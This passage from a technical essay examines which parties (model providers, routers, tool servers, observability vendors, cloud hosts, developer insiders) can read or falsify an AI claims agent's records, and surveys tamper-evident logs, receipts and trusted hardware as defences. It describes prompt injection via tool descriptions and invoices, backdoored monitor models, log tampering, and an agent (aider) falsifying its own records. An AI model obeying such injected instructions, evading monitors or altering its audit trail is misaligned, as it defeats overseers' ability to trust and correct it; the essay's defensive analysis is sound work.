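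The provider can also see nearly an entire run from the last request alone, because the harness sends the whole message list again at every step. In the €8,400 claim, that request contains the customer's message, her claim file, the invoice and the payment order. It would include the handler's approval at 10:12 only if the harness had added it to the list, and the payments server's answer would appear only in the harness's copy.

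The provider's staff could change a reply before it leaves, answer from a cheaper model than the one the insurer pays for, or delete stored copies early. The harness's log is little help against a reply changed inside the provider, because the harness never received the original. It does help if the provider later edits its stored copy or denies having sent a reply, because the harness and perhaps the router also hold copies. Dai and colleagues did the reverse, using the provider's copies to check the operator's ledger.

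The insurer loses most of these checks if it buys a finished claims agent that the provider hosts. The provider then also runs the harness, so rejected replies, retries and tool calls all happen on its machines. The insurer has no local log, and the provider may hold the only full trace.

The product then determines what the insurer can see. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) finds that customers of Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, have to keep polling a log that covers only a recent window, with no searchable history and no alerts on unexpected behaviour. Exporting the trace to a separate vendor would give the insurer a longer history, but the host's software would still write every entry. The logs of the document server and the payments server would remain independent unless the host runs those servers too.

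### Why a router has to read the traffic

Developers use routers to manage keys, switch between models, cut costs and keep working when one provider fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). A typical router, like the model provider, handles the whole conversation in plaintext.

Xie and colleagues explain that the harness's encrypted connection ends at the router. The router decrypts the request, checks who sent it and chooses one of its own accounts with a model provider. It then attaches that account's key and forwards the request to the provider over a second encrypted connection. Both connections are safe from a wiretapper, but the router can read the prompts and tool results, any passwords in them, and the replies.

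The harness cannot detect whether a reply from the provider has been replaced. Suppose the invoice is genuine and the model orders payment to the customer's real account, ending in 13, but a dishonest employee at the router company has set its software to change 13 to 31. The harness receives a valid payment order and carries it out. The trace and the payments log both accurately record an account ending in 31, so comparing them, which exposed the vendor's tampering in earlier examples, does not reveal the change.

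The model provider's copy would show that the model ordered a payment to 13. Unless the router changed the number back in later requests, the provider's own records would be inconsistent, because the next request would quote the earlier reply with 31 in it. Even if the router did change it back, comparing the provider's copy with the harness's copy would still reveal the difference. But the insurer might struggle to obtain the provider's copy. The requests arrived under the router company's account, so the provider may regard that company as its customer and refuse to share its copy with anyone else.

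Researchers have found routers that alter tool calls or copy secrets. Hardware isolation can confine the plaintext to a small part of the router. Without such isolation, the insurer has to choose a router company it trusts or connect to the provider directly.

### Tool servers and the observability vendor

Tool servers are ordinary web services that send their output to a language model. When a conventional program receives a repair invoice, it extracts the amount and the account number, whereas a language model reads the whole text, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can change what the agent does next.

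A tool server sees only the calls it receives, so the payments server sees the amount, account and time but nothing about the burst pipe. A dishonest server can try to see more. In one of Podala Narasimha's attack scenarios, an outside server that the operator approved months earlier changes its tool's description to include an instruction for the agent to read a secret and include it in the next call. He proposes a gateway that stores a fingerprint of each description at approval and quarantines the server if the description changes. A server can also return false results, such as confirming a payment it never made. The harness would record the confirmation accurately, but the customer's bank would have no matching payment.

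An AI agent's trace is more sensitive than the error counts and response times that companies have long sent to outside vendors, because it contains the customer's address and bank details and the invoice. The observability vendor can rewrite or delete entries after they arrive, hold back an alert, or change what the monitor looks for. The insurer could detect changes to entries by keeping the harness's local log and comparing it with the vendor's copy.

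The monitor in the example is a language model, so the vendor may in turn send each trace to its own model provider. The customer's papers would then reach a company with which the insurer has no contract.

### The agent acts under the operator's name

An agent usually has no authority of its own and acts with credentials that the operator gave it. One of Podala Narasimha's ten classes of threat is an agent that uses its own broad account when it should use the authority of the person who asked. At the insurer, a single account called "claims-agent" might make every payment. The payments log would then be accurate but would not show who requested the €8,400 payment. A junior handler could also use the agent to make a payment that the handler's own account would not allow.

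He proposes that the gateway exchange the handler's login token for a narrower one that names both the handler and the agent. The tool server then permits only what both may do, and it logs both names. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies the same rule to longer chains in which one agent delegates to another, so the last agent may do only what every party in the chain may do. If the handler may pay up to €5,000 and the agent up to €20,000, a payment that the handler requests through the agent can't exceed €5,000. Tallam's test program computed the permitted actions correctly for all 5,000 random chains, though it only simulated the agents and the systems around them.

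The agent also produces part of its own record. The notes in its memory and the reasons it gives for a payment are model output, so an investigator who relies on them is relying on the system under investigation. An agent with access to the log file can also alter it, as in the attacks that Pirch and colleagues tested. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can reach the model and the gateway but no other outside service. The gateway logs every tool call, and the machines' control software separately logs each change that reaches it.

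### Which of these parties two architecture papers consider

Tallam and Podala Narasimha both propose designs for companies that run agents, and each lists five kinds of adversary. In Tallam's design, a single policy checker, called the reasoning plane, reviews every action before it happens, and the company's existing network, identity, endpoint and data systems carry out the checker's decisions. Podala Narasimha's design is for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines.

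| Party or cause | Tallam | Podala Narasimha |
|---|---|---|
| User | Malicious, or an attacker with stolen credentials | Someone who tries to exceed their own authority through the agent |
| Operator's staff | Insiders with elevated authority | Low-privilege insiders only |
| Author of content the agent reads | Adversary | Adversary |
| Tool server | Adversary | Adversary |
| AI agent | A malicious agent working with others | Wholly under the attacker's control, as is the code it generates |
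| Model provider | Not listed | Outside the trust boundary, but not a listed adversary |
| Router or gateway | Not listed | Trusted |
| Cloud host | Security of the underlying platform out of scope | Underlying machines and control software trusted |
| Observability vendor | Choice of log storage out of scope | Not listed |
| Evaluator, authority | Not listed | Not listed |
| Failure with no adversary | Not listed | Listed |

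Both papers cover the people and software that might misuse the agent, but mostly leave out the companies that hold its records. That omission is reasonable for designs mainly meant to stop harmful actions, since a falsified log doesn't by itself move money. But both designs are also meant to provide a reliable audit trail, and a company that holds the records could alter them.

In Tallam's own test of the audit trail, a program deleted one record at a random position from a sealed log, 2,000 times. A plain hash chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed those that removed the last record, because no later entry refers to it. When the program also kept a separate signed statement of the latest entry, it caught all 2,000.

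A miss rate of 11.8% suggests short logs, of roughly eight or nine entries. In a log of 1,000 entries, a random deletion would hit the last one only 0.1% of the time, so the plain chain would appear to catch nearly every deletion. But a vendor who wanted to hide the latest payment would delete the last entry on purpose, and the plain chain would miss it every time. The signed statement helps only if the vendor can't suppress it, as Tallam acknowledges.

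The reasoning plane makes every decision and also signs every record, so whoever takes it over can sign false records. Tallam places the plane inside the trust boundary, calls its compromise catastrophic, and concludes that the audit trail's integrity has to depend on something outside the plane.

The two papers treat gateways differently depending on who runs them. Podala Narasimha trusts a gateway that the operator runs on its own machines. Xie and colleagues study software that does much the same job, but they treat the company running it as the adversary and assume that the model provider is honest. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), which proposes a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, assumes that attackers cannot delete or modify recorded events. Such a monitor may work well against a manipulated agent, but the assumption excludes a dishonest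 vendor, administrator or cloud host.

Podala Narasimha lists "benign failure", in which no adversary is present, because he expects runaway loops to be the most likely harm in practice. In his example, an agent keeps restarting a program that fails because of a faulty database, and each restart makes the outage worse. A limit on repeated actions stops this just as it would stop an attacker. He reports no measurements, so the ranking is his judgement. His definition covers only harmful actions, so it omits a harness that accidentally loses entries from the record, as SWE-agent did, and the other list omits it too.

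### One company in several roles

The last column of the table of parties is useful only if different companies keep the records. Podala Narasimha's comparison of the three large cloud companies shows how easily one company can keep most of them. An operator using Amazon's cloud can run the agent on its Kubernetes service, reach the model through Bedrock, keep audit records in CloudTrail and detect intrusions with GuardDuty. Microsoft and Google offer equivalents of all four. In such an arrangement, the cloud company runs the model and answers the requests, even if another company developed the model.

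Suppose the insurer moves its harness, model access, traces, monitor and claim documents to one such company. The payments log, the only record kept elsewhere, would still show that €8,400 went to an account ending in 31. But if someone at the cloud company rewrote the other records, no outside record would show the invoice the account number came from, the model's payment order or the time of the approval. In Tallam's design, the network, identity, endpoint and data systems each sign a statement of what they did, so an auditor can compare the statements. That check is much weaker if one company runs all four systems.

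Concentration also extends the reach of other parties. Anyone with the master password can open everything in the cloud account, and a court needs to send only one order.

There is still a good case for relying on a large company, because it probably has more and better security staff than the insurer or a small vendor. But better security doesn't remove the trade-off between privacy and cross-checking. Suppose again that three separate companies each have a 5% chance of a break-in, and that a single large company used in their place has a 0.5% chance. The chance that an intruder reads about the payment falls from 14.3% to 0.5%, but the chance that an intruder can alter every copy rises from 0.0125% to 0.5%, which is forty times as high.

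Reputation is another reason to trust a large company. If falsifying a record gains €8,400 and the chance of detection is one in a thousand, cheating pays on average unless getting caught would cost more than about €8.4 million. A company with thousands of business customers could easily lose more than that. The argument therefore works even at low detection rates, but it needs some chance of detection. If the company holds every copy of an entry, the insurer can't detect falsification by comparing records and has to rely on a whistleblower or a thorough auditor.

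Contracts and audits can provide part of what is missing. A contract can set how long the company keeps traces, who may open them and how soon it must report a break-in, in addition to any legal requirements. An auditor can inspect whether the company follows those rules. But the insurer has little information before it signs. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the results, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index used public information and correspondence with developers, so a large customer may learn more in negotiations, but a small insurer may not be able to.

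One compromise is for the large company to keep the traces while someone else holds a daily fingerprint of them. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the customer and would expose any later change to the traces.

### Insiders at AI developers

Reputation restrains a company's employees less than it restrains the company. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) rates nation-states as the most likely to secretly tamper with an advanced AI model and insiders at AI developers as "moderately likely". These ratings are expert judgements without numerical probabilities. The two groups overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. The threat of prosecution deters some insiders, but insiders start with legitimate access and know where the monitoring has gaps.

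Banerjee and Aarne worry about both junior staff and executives. Junior researchers and engineers work directly with training data and model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and attract less attention than executives. Executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews of their conduct. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability.

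The report is about tampering with models, not with customers' logs, but such tampering can also affect monitoring because a monitor may itself be a language model. An insider could train a backdoor into a model, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A monitor with such a backdoor might fail to flag any trace that contains the trigger. A fingerprint of the trace wouldn't reveal this, because the trace would be complete and unaltered. If the insurer's agent runs on the same model as the monitor, one insider could affect both.

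Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep tamper-proof logs, require several people to approve a new model before it goes into service, and regularly check that the model in service matches the approved one. These measures should work well against a single engineer but are weaker against an executive who can override them, unless someone outside the company keeps a copy of the logs or takes part in the approval. Banerjee and Aarne also say that many of the security measures in their report slow development, which discourages companies from adopting them.

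A customer can take a precaution without the developer's help by buying from several developers and using their models to check each other. The insurer could run its agent on one developer's model and its monitor on another's, so that an insider at either company would affect only one of the two. The choice of developers is fairly narrow, because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Using a second developer may also mean that a second company reads the customer's papers. If the insurer reaches both models through the same cloud company to avoid this, that company can read and change the traffic to both.

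## What tamper-evident logs can prove after a machine is compromised

An intruder who takes over the insurer's rented machine controls the harness, the local log and every key stored there. Cryptography can't stop the intruder from changing or deleting the log, but it can make some changes detectable, depending on when the harness wrote an entry and what other parties held at the time of the break-in.

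### Hash chains and their weak point

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that have the same fingerprint. A hash chain computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If someone changes 31 to 13 in the 10:07 payment order, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. Correcting that fingerprint creates a mismatch at the next entry, and so on to the end of the file.

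An intruder who controls the whole log file can alter an entry and then recompute every fingerprint from that entry to the end. The formula uses no secret, and a laptop can recompute a million fingerprints in seconds. The falsified log then has a valid chain, and only someone who kept a copy of one of the replaced fingerprints can detect the change.

Adding a secret key to the calculation protects the log against people who can edit the file but can't read the key. However, the harness needs the key for each new entry, so the key is normally on the same machine, where the intruder can find it.

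### Keys that the machine erases

Cryptographers found a partial remedy in the 1990s. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a logging machine that an attacker might capture and a trusted machine that it contacts only occasionally. The two machines share a starting key, *A*₁. For each entry, the logging machine does the following:

1. It encrypts the entry with a key derived from the current key *A*ⱼ.
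2. It extends the hash chain.
3. It seals the new fingerprint with *A*ⱼ, using a calculation that nobody can repeat without the key.
4. It computes the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ), and erases *A*ⱼ.

Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 400 and finds *A*₄₀₁ can compute *A*₄₀₂ but not *A*₄₀₀. Replacing entry 250 would require *A*₂₅₀, which no longer exists on the machine. The trusted machine still has *A*₁, so it can compute every later key and check every seal. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward integrity, which Bellare and Yee formally defined.

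The intruder can't read the log's earlier entries either, because the machine has erased their encryption keys too. The intruder therefore couldn't get the customer's address from the insurer's old entries, but might still find it in the claim file.

The intruder can still delete entries 300 to 400 but can't write a new entry 300, because that requires *A*₃₀₀. The trusted machine will find a gap or a log without a proper closing entry, but it can't determine whether the missing entries recorded misconduct or ordinary work. Schneier and Kelsey point out that only physical means, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout, can prevent deletion. In their scheme, the logging machine also registers each new log with the trusted machine, so an intruder can't delete the file and claim it never existed.

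The method depends on the machine really erasing its keys. If the cloud host saves a snapshot of the rented machine's memory at noon, the snapshot contains the noon key, and anyone who obtains it can forge every entry from then on. The starting key is just as sensitive, because anyone who holds it to check the seals can also forge them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) removes this second risk by using public-key cryptography, which lets someone check a log without being able to forge it.

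No version of the method protects entries written after the break-in. In a 2006 mailing-list post, *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. quotes Kelsey's own caveat that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

Schneier and Kelsey consider their scheme useful only when the logging machine lacks a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one. With such a connection, the logging machine should just send each entry as it writes it. The insurer's harness already sends its trace to the observability vendor this way. But Schneier and Kelsey assume that nobody can change an entry once the trusted machine has it, and the vendor's staff can. If the rented machine sealed each entry with a key and then erased that key, the vendor's edits would be detectable, provided that someone other than the vendor held the starting key and did the checking.

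### Merkle trees

If the insurer's auditor receives the latest fingerprint at 14:00, nobody can rewrite the 10:07 payment order and still produce the same fingerprint. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that logging machines record one another's latest fingerprints in their own logs for the same purpose.

To check a single entry against a plain hash chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that proving a randomly chosen entry belongs to a log of 80 million could take 800 MB of data this way. Their own design needed 3 KB for the same proof.

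The saving comes from a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint, the root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries, shown here with the entries numbered from 1:

```
               root
             /      \
           k          l
         /   \      /   \
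        g     h    i     j
       / \   / \  / \    |
      a   b c   d e  f   |
      |   | |   | |  |   |
      1   2 3   4 5  6   7
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree with a given root. For entry 4, the proof consists of c, g and l. The auditor hashes entry 4 to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l to get the root. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, entry 4 is in the log and unchanged.

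Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof. A log with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries has 20 levels, so a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds only 32 bytes to the proof.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains every entry in an older one, in the same order. When the example log had three entries, its root was the hash of g and c. The proof that the seven-entry log extends it consists of c, d, g and l. The auditor computes the old root from g and c, then the new root from all four hashes. Because both calculations use the same g and c, the first three entries can't have changed. For 2²⁰ entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

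Crosby and Wallach's design never relies on the log keeper being honest, so it suits the observability vendor better than forward integrity does. The vendor would sign a new root after each entry, and auditors would demand proofs. The insurer would have to pass each root to the auditors immediately, so that nobody at the insurer could later help the vendor rewrite the entry. At least one auditor has to be incorruptible, and the auditors have to carry out their checks.

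The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, which is probably far more than the insurer needs. It can also delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. This would help an insurer that must limit how long it keeps customers' papers.

### Two versions of one log

A dishonest vendor can keep two logs and show them to different parties, without altering anything either party has already seen. For example, the insurer's auditor sees a log in which the €8,400 went to an account ending in 31, while a court sees one in which it went to an account ending in 13. Each log has its own root, and the vendor can supply valid inclusion and consistency proofs for both. This is called equivocation, a fork or a split view.

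Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat the system's checks by showing different views to different clients, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The auditor and the court could catch the vendor by comparing roots. Two signed roots for the same number of entries should be identical, and a mismatch is evidence against the vendor because the vendor signed both. If one log is longer, they can ask the vendor for a consistency proof, which it can't produce. But they may not know of each other, or may not think to compare roots.

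Witnesses can make this comparison routinely. According to Transparency.dev, a website about verifiable logs, a witness signs a new root from the log only after checking that it is consistent with the roots the witness signed before. Readers reject any root without enough witness signatures. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, so the customer's papers stay private.

The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If readers require four of five, any two groups of four share at least three witnesses. All three would have to sign both versions, so the log is safe even if two witnesses are dishonest. If readers require only three of five, two groups may share just one witness, so bribing that witness is enough to get both versions accepted. However, under the stricter rule, the log can't publish an accepted root while two witnesses are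 offline. The stricter rule also assumes that the witnesses are independent, so it doesn't protect against someone with a single administrator password that controls all five servers.

Newer logs protect readers better than Certificate Transparency does. Valsorda writes in a blog post that clients of the newer logs check inclusion proofs, whereas Certificate Transparency clients accept a signed timestamp. A log can issue that timestamp and then fail to add the entry.

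### An anchor at 14:00 and a break-in at 14:07

An anchor is a root stored where an intruder can't change it, for example with witnesses. Suppose the harness keeps its log on the rented machine and anchors the root every hour. It does so at 14:00, and an intruder takes full control of the machine at 14:07.

| Entry | What protects it | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 10:07, the €8,400 payment order | The 14:00 root | Whether a surviving copy is genuine |
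| 14:03, a second payment order | Only erased keys or a copy sent elsewhere before 14:07 | Whether it changed, if the harness used either safeguard |
| 14:07, the entry in progress | Perhaps nothing, because its key may still be in memory | Possibly nothing |
| 14:20, a third payment order | Nothing | That the entry existed by 15:00, if the 15:00 root includes it |

The intruder can't change the 10:07 entry without being detected, but can still delete it. If no other copy exists, the 14:00 root shows only that the log once had different contents.

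The 14:03 entry was true when the harness wrote it, but no outsider holds a root that includes it. Without further protection, the intruder can rewrite the entry and anchor the false version at 15:00. If the key used to authenticate the entry had already been erased, the intruder could not rewrite it undetected. A copy that reached the vendor at 14:03 would both expose a rewrite and preserve the original text. The intruder would then need help from the vendor's side to get the false version accepted.

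The 14:20 entry can pass every check and still be false. The intruder has the current key, so the entry's seal is correct. The entry also fits the chain, and the 15:00 root is consistent with the 14:00 root. As with aider's falsified records, passing these checks shows only that nobody changed the entry after 15:00.

Investigators also rarely know when an intruder arrived. If the break-in happened at 13:40 and the insurer first noticed something wrong at 14:07, the 14:00 anchor preserved twenty minutes of entries that may be false. An anchor shows only that an entry existed by a given time, so the insurer has to date the break-in from other evidence, such as the cloud host's login records.

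More frequent anchoring would have helped only with the 14:03 entry. At one entry per second, the seven minutes between the last anchor and the break-in leave about 420 entries exposed. Anchoring every minute would leave at most 60.

### *Agent Flight Recorder* and its tests

*Agent Flight Recorder* applies these methods to AI agents. It assumes that an adversary takes over the agent's host at some moment and then tries to edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different people. Each entry records the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what the tool ran and what changed, along with the sources, software versions and delegations behind the action. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and because providers may forbid logging it.

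The recorder links entries in a hash chain and gathers them into batches, each with a Merkle root *M*ₜ. It hashes this root together with the previous batch's value, *R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁), so that a missing batch breaks the sequence. It stores *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

The paper requires at least one of three assumptions to hold: the blockchain stays available and unchangeable, the verifier's keys and any outside watchers remain uncompromised, or a copy of the raw log exists off the host. With only the blockchain, an investigator can test a surviving entry but can't recover a deleted one. An off-host copy alone provides the text, but the investigator must trust whoever stored it.

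The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial entries at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. They repeated this as they added layers of protection:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle batches | With blockchain anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
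| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, the same gap that Tallam found.

The middle columns are probably too favourable for a compromised host. The test apparently left later fingerprints unchanged after tampering, since otherwise the tampering would have gone undetected by the unkeyed chain at every position. An intruder with full control could also recompute the chain and the Merkle roots, leaving only the anchors reliable. The test log also divides exactly into batches of 100, so even its last entry could belong to a complete batch. A running log usually ends in an unfinished batch, which no anchor covers yet.

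Recording took a median of 47.6 microseconds per entry, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. The extra time wouldn't noticeably slow an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply. The added time was also small in a replay of 38 real events from SWE-agent.

The cost of anchoring depends on the batch size and the blockchain. The researchers measured the computing work for 100 anchors on a test network and estimated what 100,000 entries would cost on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it:

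| Entries per batch | Longest exposure at one entry per second | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The second column would be different for a system that writes few log entries. If the insurer's harness writes one entry every ten seconds, a batch of 100 takes almost 17 minutes to fill, so anchoring at fixed time intervals would be safer. Someone also has to watch for missing anchors, because an operator or intruder can delay one on purpose.

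The insurer may not need a blockchain, because it and its vendor could name a witnessed log or a timestamping service in their contract. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that either may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree on one in advance. A blockchain is more useful when the parties to a dispute made no such agreement. They still need to know which recorder is genuine, since an operator could run two recorders under different identities and anchor a separate history for each. In the paper's design, operators publish the recorder's identity elsewhere, such as in a signed manifest.

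### Receipts from the receiving service

*Agent Flight Recorder* still leaves recording to software on the operator's side. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) has the service that receives the agent's request do the recording instead. His protocol, Sello, is meant for cases in which the agent's owner can't trust the operator, his term for the company that runs the agent. If the insurer bought a finished claims agent from a hosting company, the insurer would be the owner and the hosting company would be the operator in this sense.

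The €8,400 payment would then work as follows:

1. The agent sends the payments server an order and an access token. The token contains the insurer's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents anyone from substituting another key.
2. The payments server checks the token and makes or refuses the payment.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of the order and the reply.
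4. It encrypts the receipt for the insurer, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public log that independent witnesses check.
5. The insurer finds the receipt through a fingerprint of the token, checks the signature and the inclusion proof, and decrypts it.

In Figuera's threat model, the adversary may control the agent, the machine it runs on, the network path and all of the operator's logs. The adversary doesn't have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key, and at least one service is honest. Under these assumptions, the hosting company can change 31 to 13 in its own trace but can't forge a matching receipt.

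The receipt contains only a fingerprint of the order, so to expose the change the insurer has to reconstruct the order exactly, compute the fingerprint with each account number and see which one matches. A service may add its own fields to the receipt, and including the account number would make the check much easier.

The log also shows the public which service signed each receipt and a fingerprint of the token. An outsider could use this to count how often one token was active at the payments server, but could not tell whom the insurer paid.

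If someone steals the payments server's signing key, they can issue false receipts until the server's owner revokes the key. Backdating receipts doesn't get around the revocation, because Sello uses the time when the public log added a receipt, not the time written in it. Receipts logged before the revocation still count as valid, including any the thief issued.

Figuera measured speed but didn't stage any attacks, and his security analysis is informal. On a laptop, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. A signed receipt was 467 bytes. The log was simulated on the same laptop, so the timings don't include the delay in reaching a real one.

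A bigger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment systems could make settlement depend on them, or customers could pay more for services that issue them. The insurer could ask for receipts in its contract with the payments company, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get them.

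### What a valid proof can miss

*Agent Flight Recorder* can detect a missing batch, but not a payment order that the harness never passed to the recorder. The paper suggests running the software that handles tool calls on hardware that can attest to its code, which would make the recorder harder to bypass, but the researchers haven't built this.

Sello could reveal such a payment, because the receipt comes from the payments server. But it misses actions that involve no outside service, such as a change to the agent's memory, and calls to services that don't issue receipts. A lack of receipts may therefore mean that the agent did nothing or that nobody recorded what it did. Figuera proposes that selected services send regular signals whether or not the agent calls them, so that a missing signal would be suspicious. This too is only a sketch, and he notes that an operator could block the signals.

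A log can also withhold receipts from the insurer. If it holds twenty matching receipts, it can return only ten, each with a valid proof. The insurer could instead download the whole log and search it, or have services publish to several logs and query them all. Figuera also mentions having logs sign a statement that their answer is complete, but Sello doesn't yet provide this.

Signatures don't protect against a dishonest signer. The payments company could sign a receipt for a payment it never made, or work with the hosting company so that a false receipt matches a false trace. It could also sign a new receipt for an old payment. Sello treats receipts with the same details and a timestamp in the same second as one event, so it would count a copy with a later timestamp as a separate event. Figuera's main defence is to compare receipts from several services, since a real claim usually involves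 more than one. In the insurer's case, the document server's receipts could confirm that the agent fetched the claim file, but only the customer's bank could confirm that the money arrived.

The proofs can fail to reveal fraud even when every signer is honest. For example, if a malicious router changes the account number before the order reaches the harness, the payments server signs a receipt that accurately records the altered order.

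## Designs that do not trust the cloud host or the router

Two recent designs try to stop a router from altering an order and a cloud host from reading the claim file, which receipts and anchored logs can't do. Both run the sensitive software in hardware that the machine's owner can't see inside.

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area designed so that the machine's owner can't read or change its contents. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software running in that area. The insurer needs both, because isolation is of little use if the insurer can't tell whether the isolated program is the one it approved.

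### How the hardware keeps the host out

A cloud host controls a rented machine through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Cloud companies restrict their staff through background checks and access audits, but these measures don't remove the host's technical control.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD removes most of the need to trust the cloud host's hypervisor. A small separate processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. It also checks who owns each page of memory, so the virtual machine can detect a hypervisor that swaps pages or puts back old contents.

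The hypervisor can still pause the virtual machine or switch it off. The protection also ends when data leaves memory, so the software has to encrypt its own network traffic and files. If the insurer's harness ran on such a machine but kept sending its traces to the observability vendor, the vendor could still read them.

### From launch to the first plaintext

Attestation on AMD's chips works roughly as follows:

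1. The insurer, or someone it trusts, builds the approved software in advance and computes the fingerprint that the chip should report. The build has to be identical to the last byte, since even a timestamp inside a file changes the fingerprint.
2. At launch, the chip's separate processor hashes each page of initial memory together with its address, its type and the previous hash. The final hash, called the measurement, covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, the start-up files and the state in which the processor begins.
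3. The insurer's client sends a fresh random number. The running software creates a key pair for its encrypted connection and requests a report that includes the random number and a hash of the public key.
4. The separate processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture.
5. The client checks the signature against AMD's certificates and makes sure AMD hasn't revoked them. It then compares the measurement, the firmware version, the random number and the key hash with what it expects, and checks that debugging is off.
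6. If everything matches, the client sends the customer's papers over the connection secured by that key.

The random number prevents the host from replaying an old report, and the key hash prevents it from forwarding a genuine report from a protected machine while the client's connection ends somewhere else.

A measurement identifies a program but is not evidence of its quality. Asad and colleagues point out that a program with a backdoor still gets a valid report. The report also does not cover a break-in after launch, or files that the software loads later, unless the measured software checks those files itself.

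### A protected platform for agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform that uses this hardware to run many agents inside one protected virtual machine. Omega runs the language model on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, which has a similar protected mode. The adversary controls the hypervisor, host operating system, device drivers, network, storage and scheduling, and can replay or forge messages and exploit weaknesses in the model. Bodea and colleagues trust the AMD and Nvidia hardware and Omega's own software. They don't defend against physical attacks, denial of service or side channels, which are leaks through by-products of computation such as timing.

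Because the model runs inside the platform, the customer's papers don't need to pass through a router or reach an outside model provider. But Omega needs a copy of the model. The experiments used published models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 120B. A developer that keeps its model secret would first have to agree to load it into the platform.

Omega builds an agent's attested identity in layers. The AMD chip measures Omega's lowest layer, which measures the layers above it as they start. The user checks these measurements once, along with a report from the graphics processor. When an agent first runs, Omega fetches its code, model and policy from a registry and measures each. After every task, Omega measures the user's request, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with the stored measurements in a short report. The insurer could use this report to check which model and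 rules produced a payment decision.

Outside tools fit this scheme less well. Bodea and colleagues want Omega to measure and authenticate a tool before it can influence an agent, and they assume the tool then behaves as measured. The insurer's payments company may be unwilling to attest its servers. Even if the document server were attested, its measurement wouldn't show that an invoice stored there was genuine.

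Agents on Omega can't access the network or disk directly. Every model request, tool call and message to another agent goes through Omega's software, which checks tool calls and messages against the policy and records all three in an append-only log. Omega encrypts stored entries and numbers them with a trusted counter, which reveals whether the host has restored an older version. Users receive the relevant log entries with each result, and attestation shows that those entries came from a genuine copy of Omega.

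This would prevent an agent from falsifying its own record, as aider did, because the agent doesn't write the log and a modified logger would have a different measurement. However, Omega writes entries in batches, so a host that cuts the power at the right moment could presumably destroy the latest ones.

Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for verifying protocols, to prove that if a user accepts the final report, the result came from a genuine Omega instance. The proof covers a Dolev-Yao attacker on the network but assumes that AMD's and Nvidia's reports are sound. The experiments measured speed and tested policies, but did not test a hostile cloud host. Without a policy, malicious instructions led agents to make forbidden tool calls in about 98% of attempts. With a policy, they never did, although blocking one of the five types of attack depended on the user refusing permission.

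The prototype also doesn't yet use the hardware privilege levels that should separate agents from Omega's own software, so the agent is less well separated from the log than the design intends. The timings were taken without the start-up checks on the upper layers.

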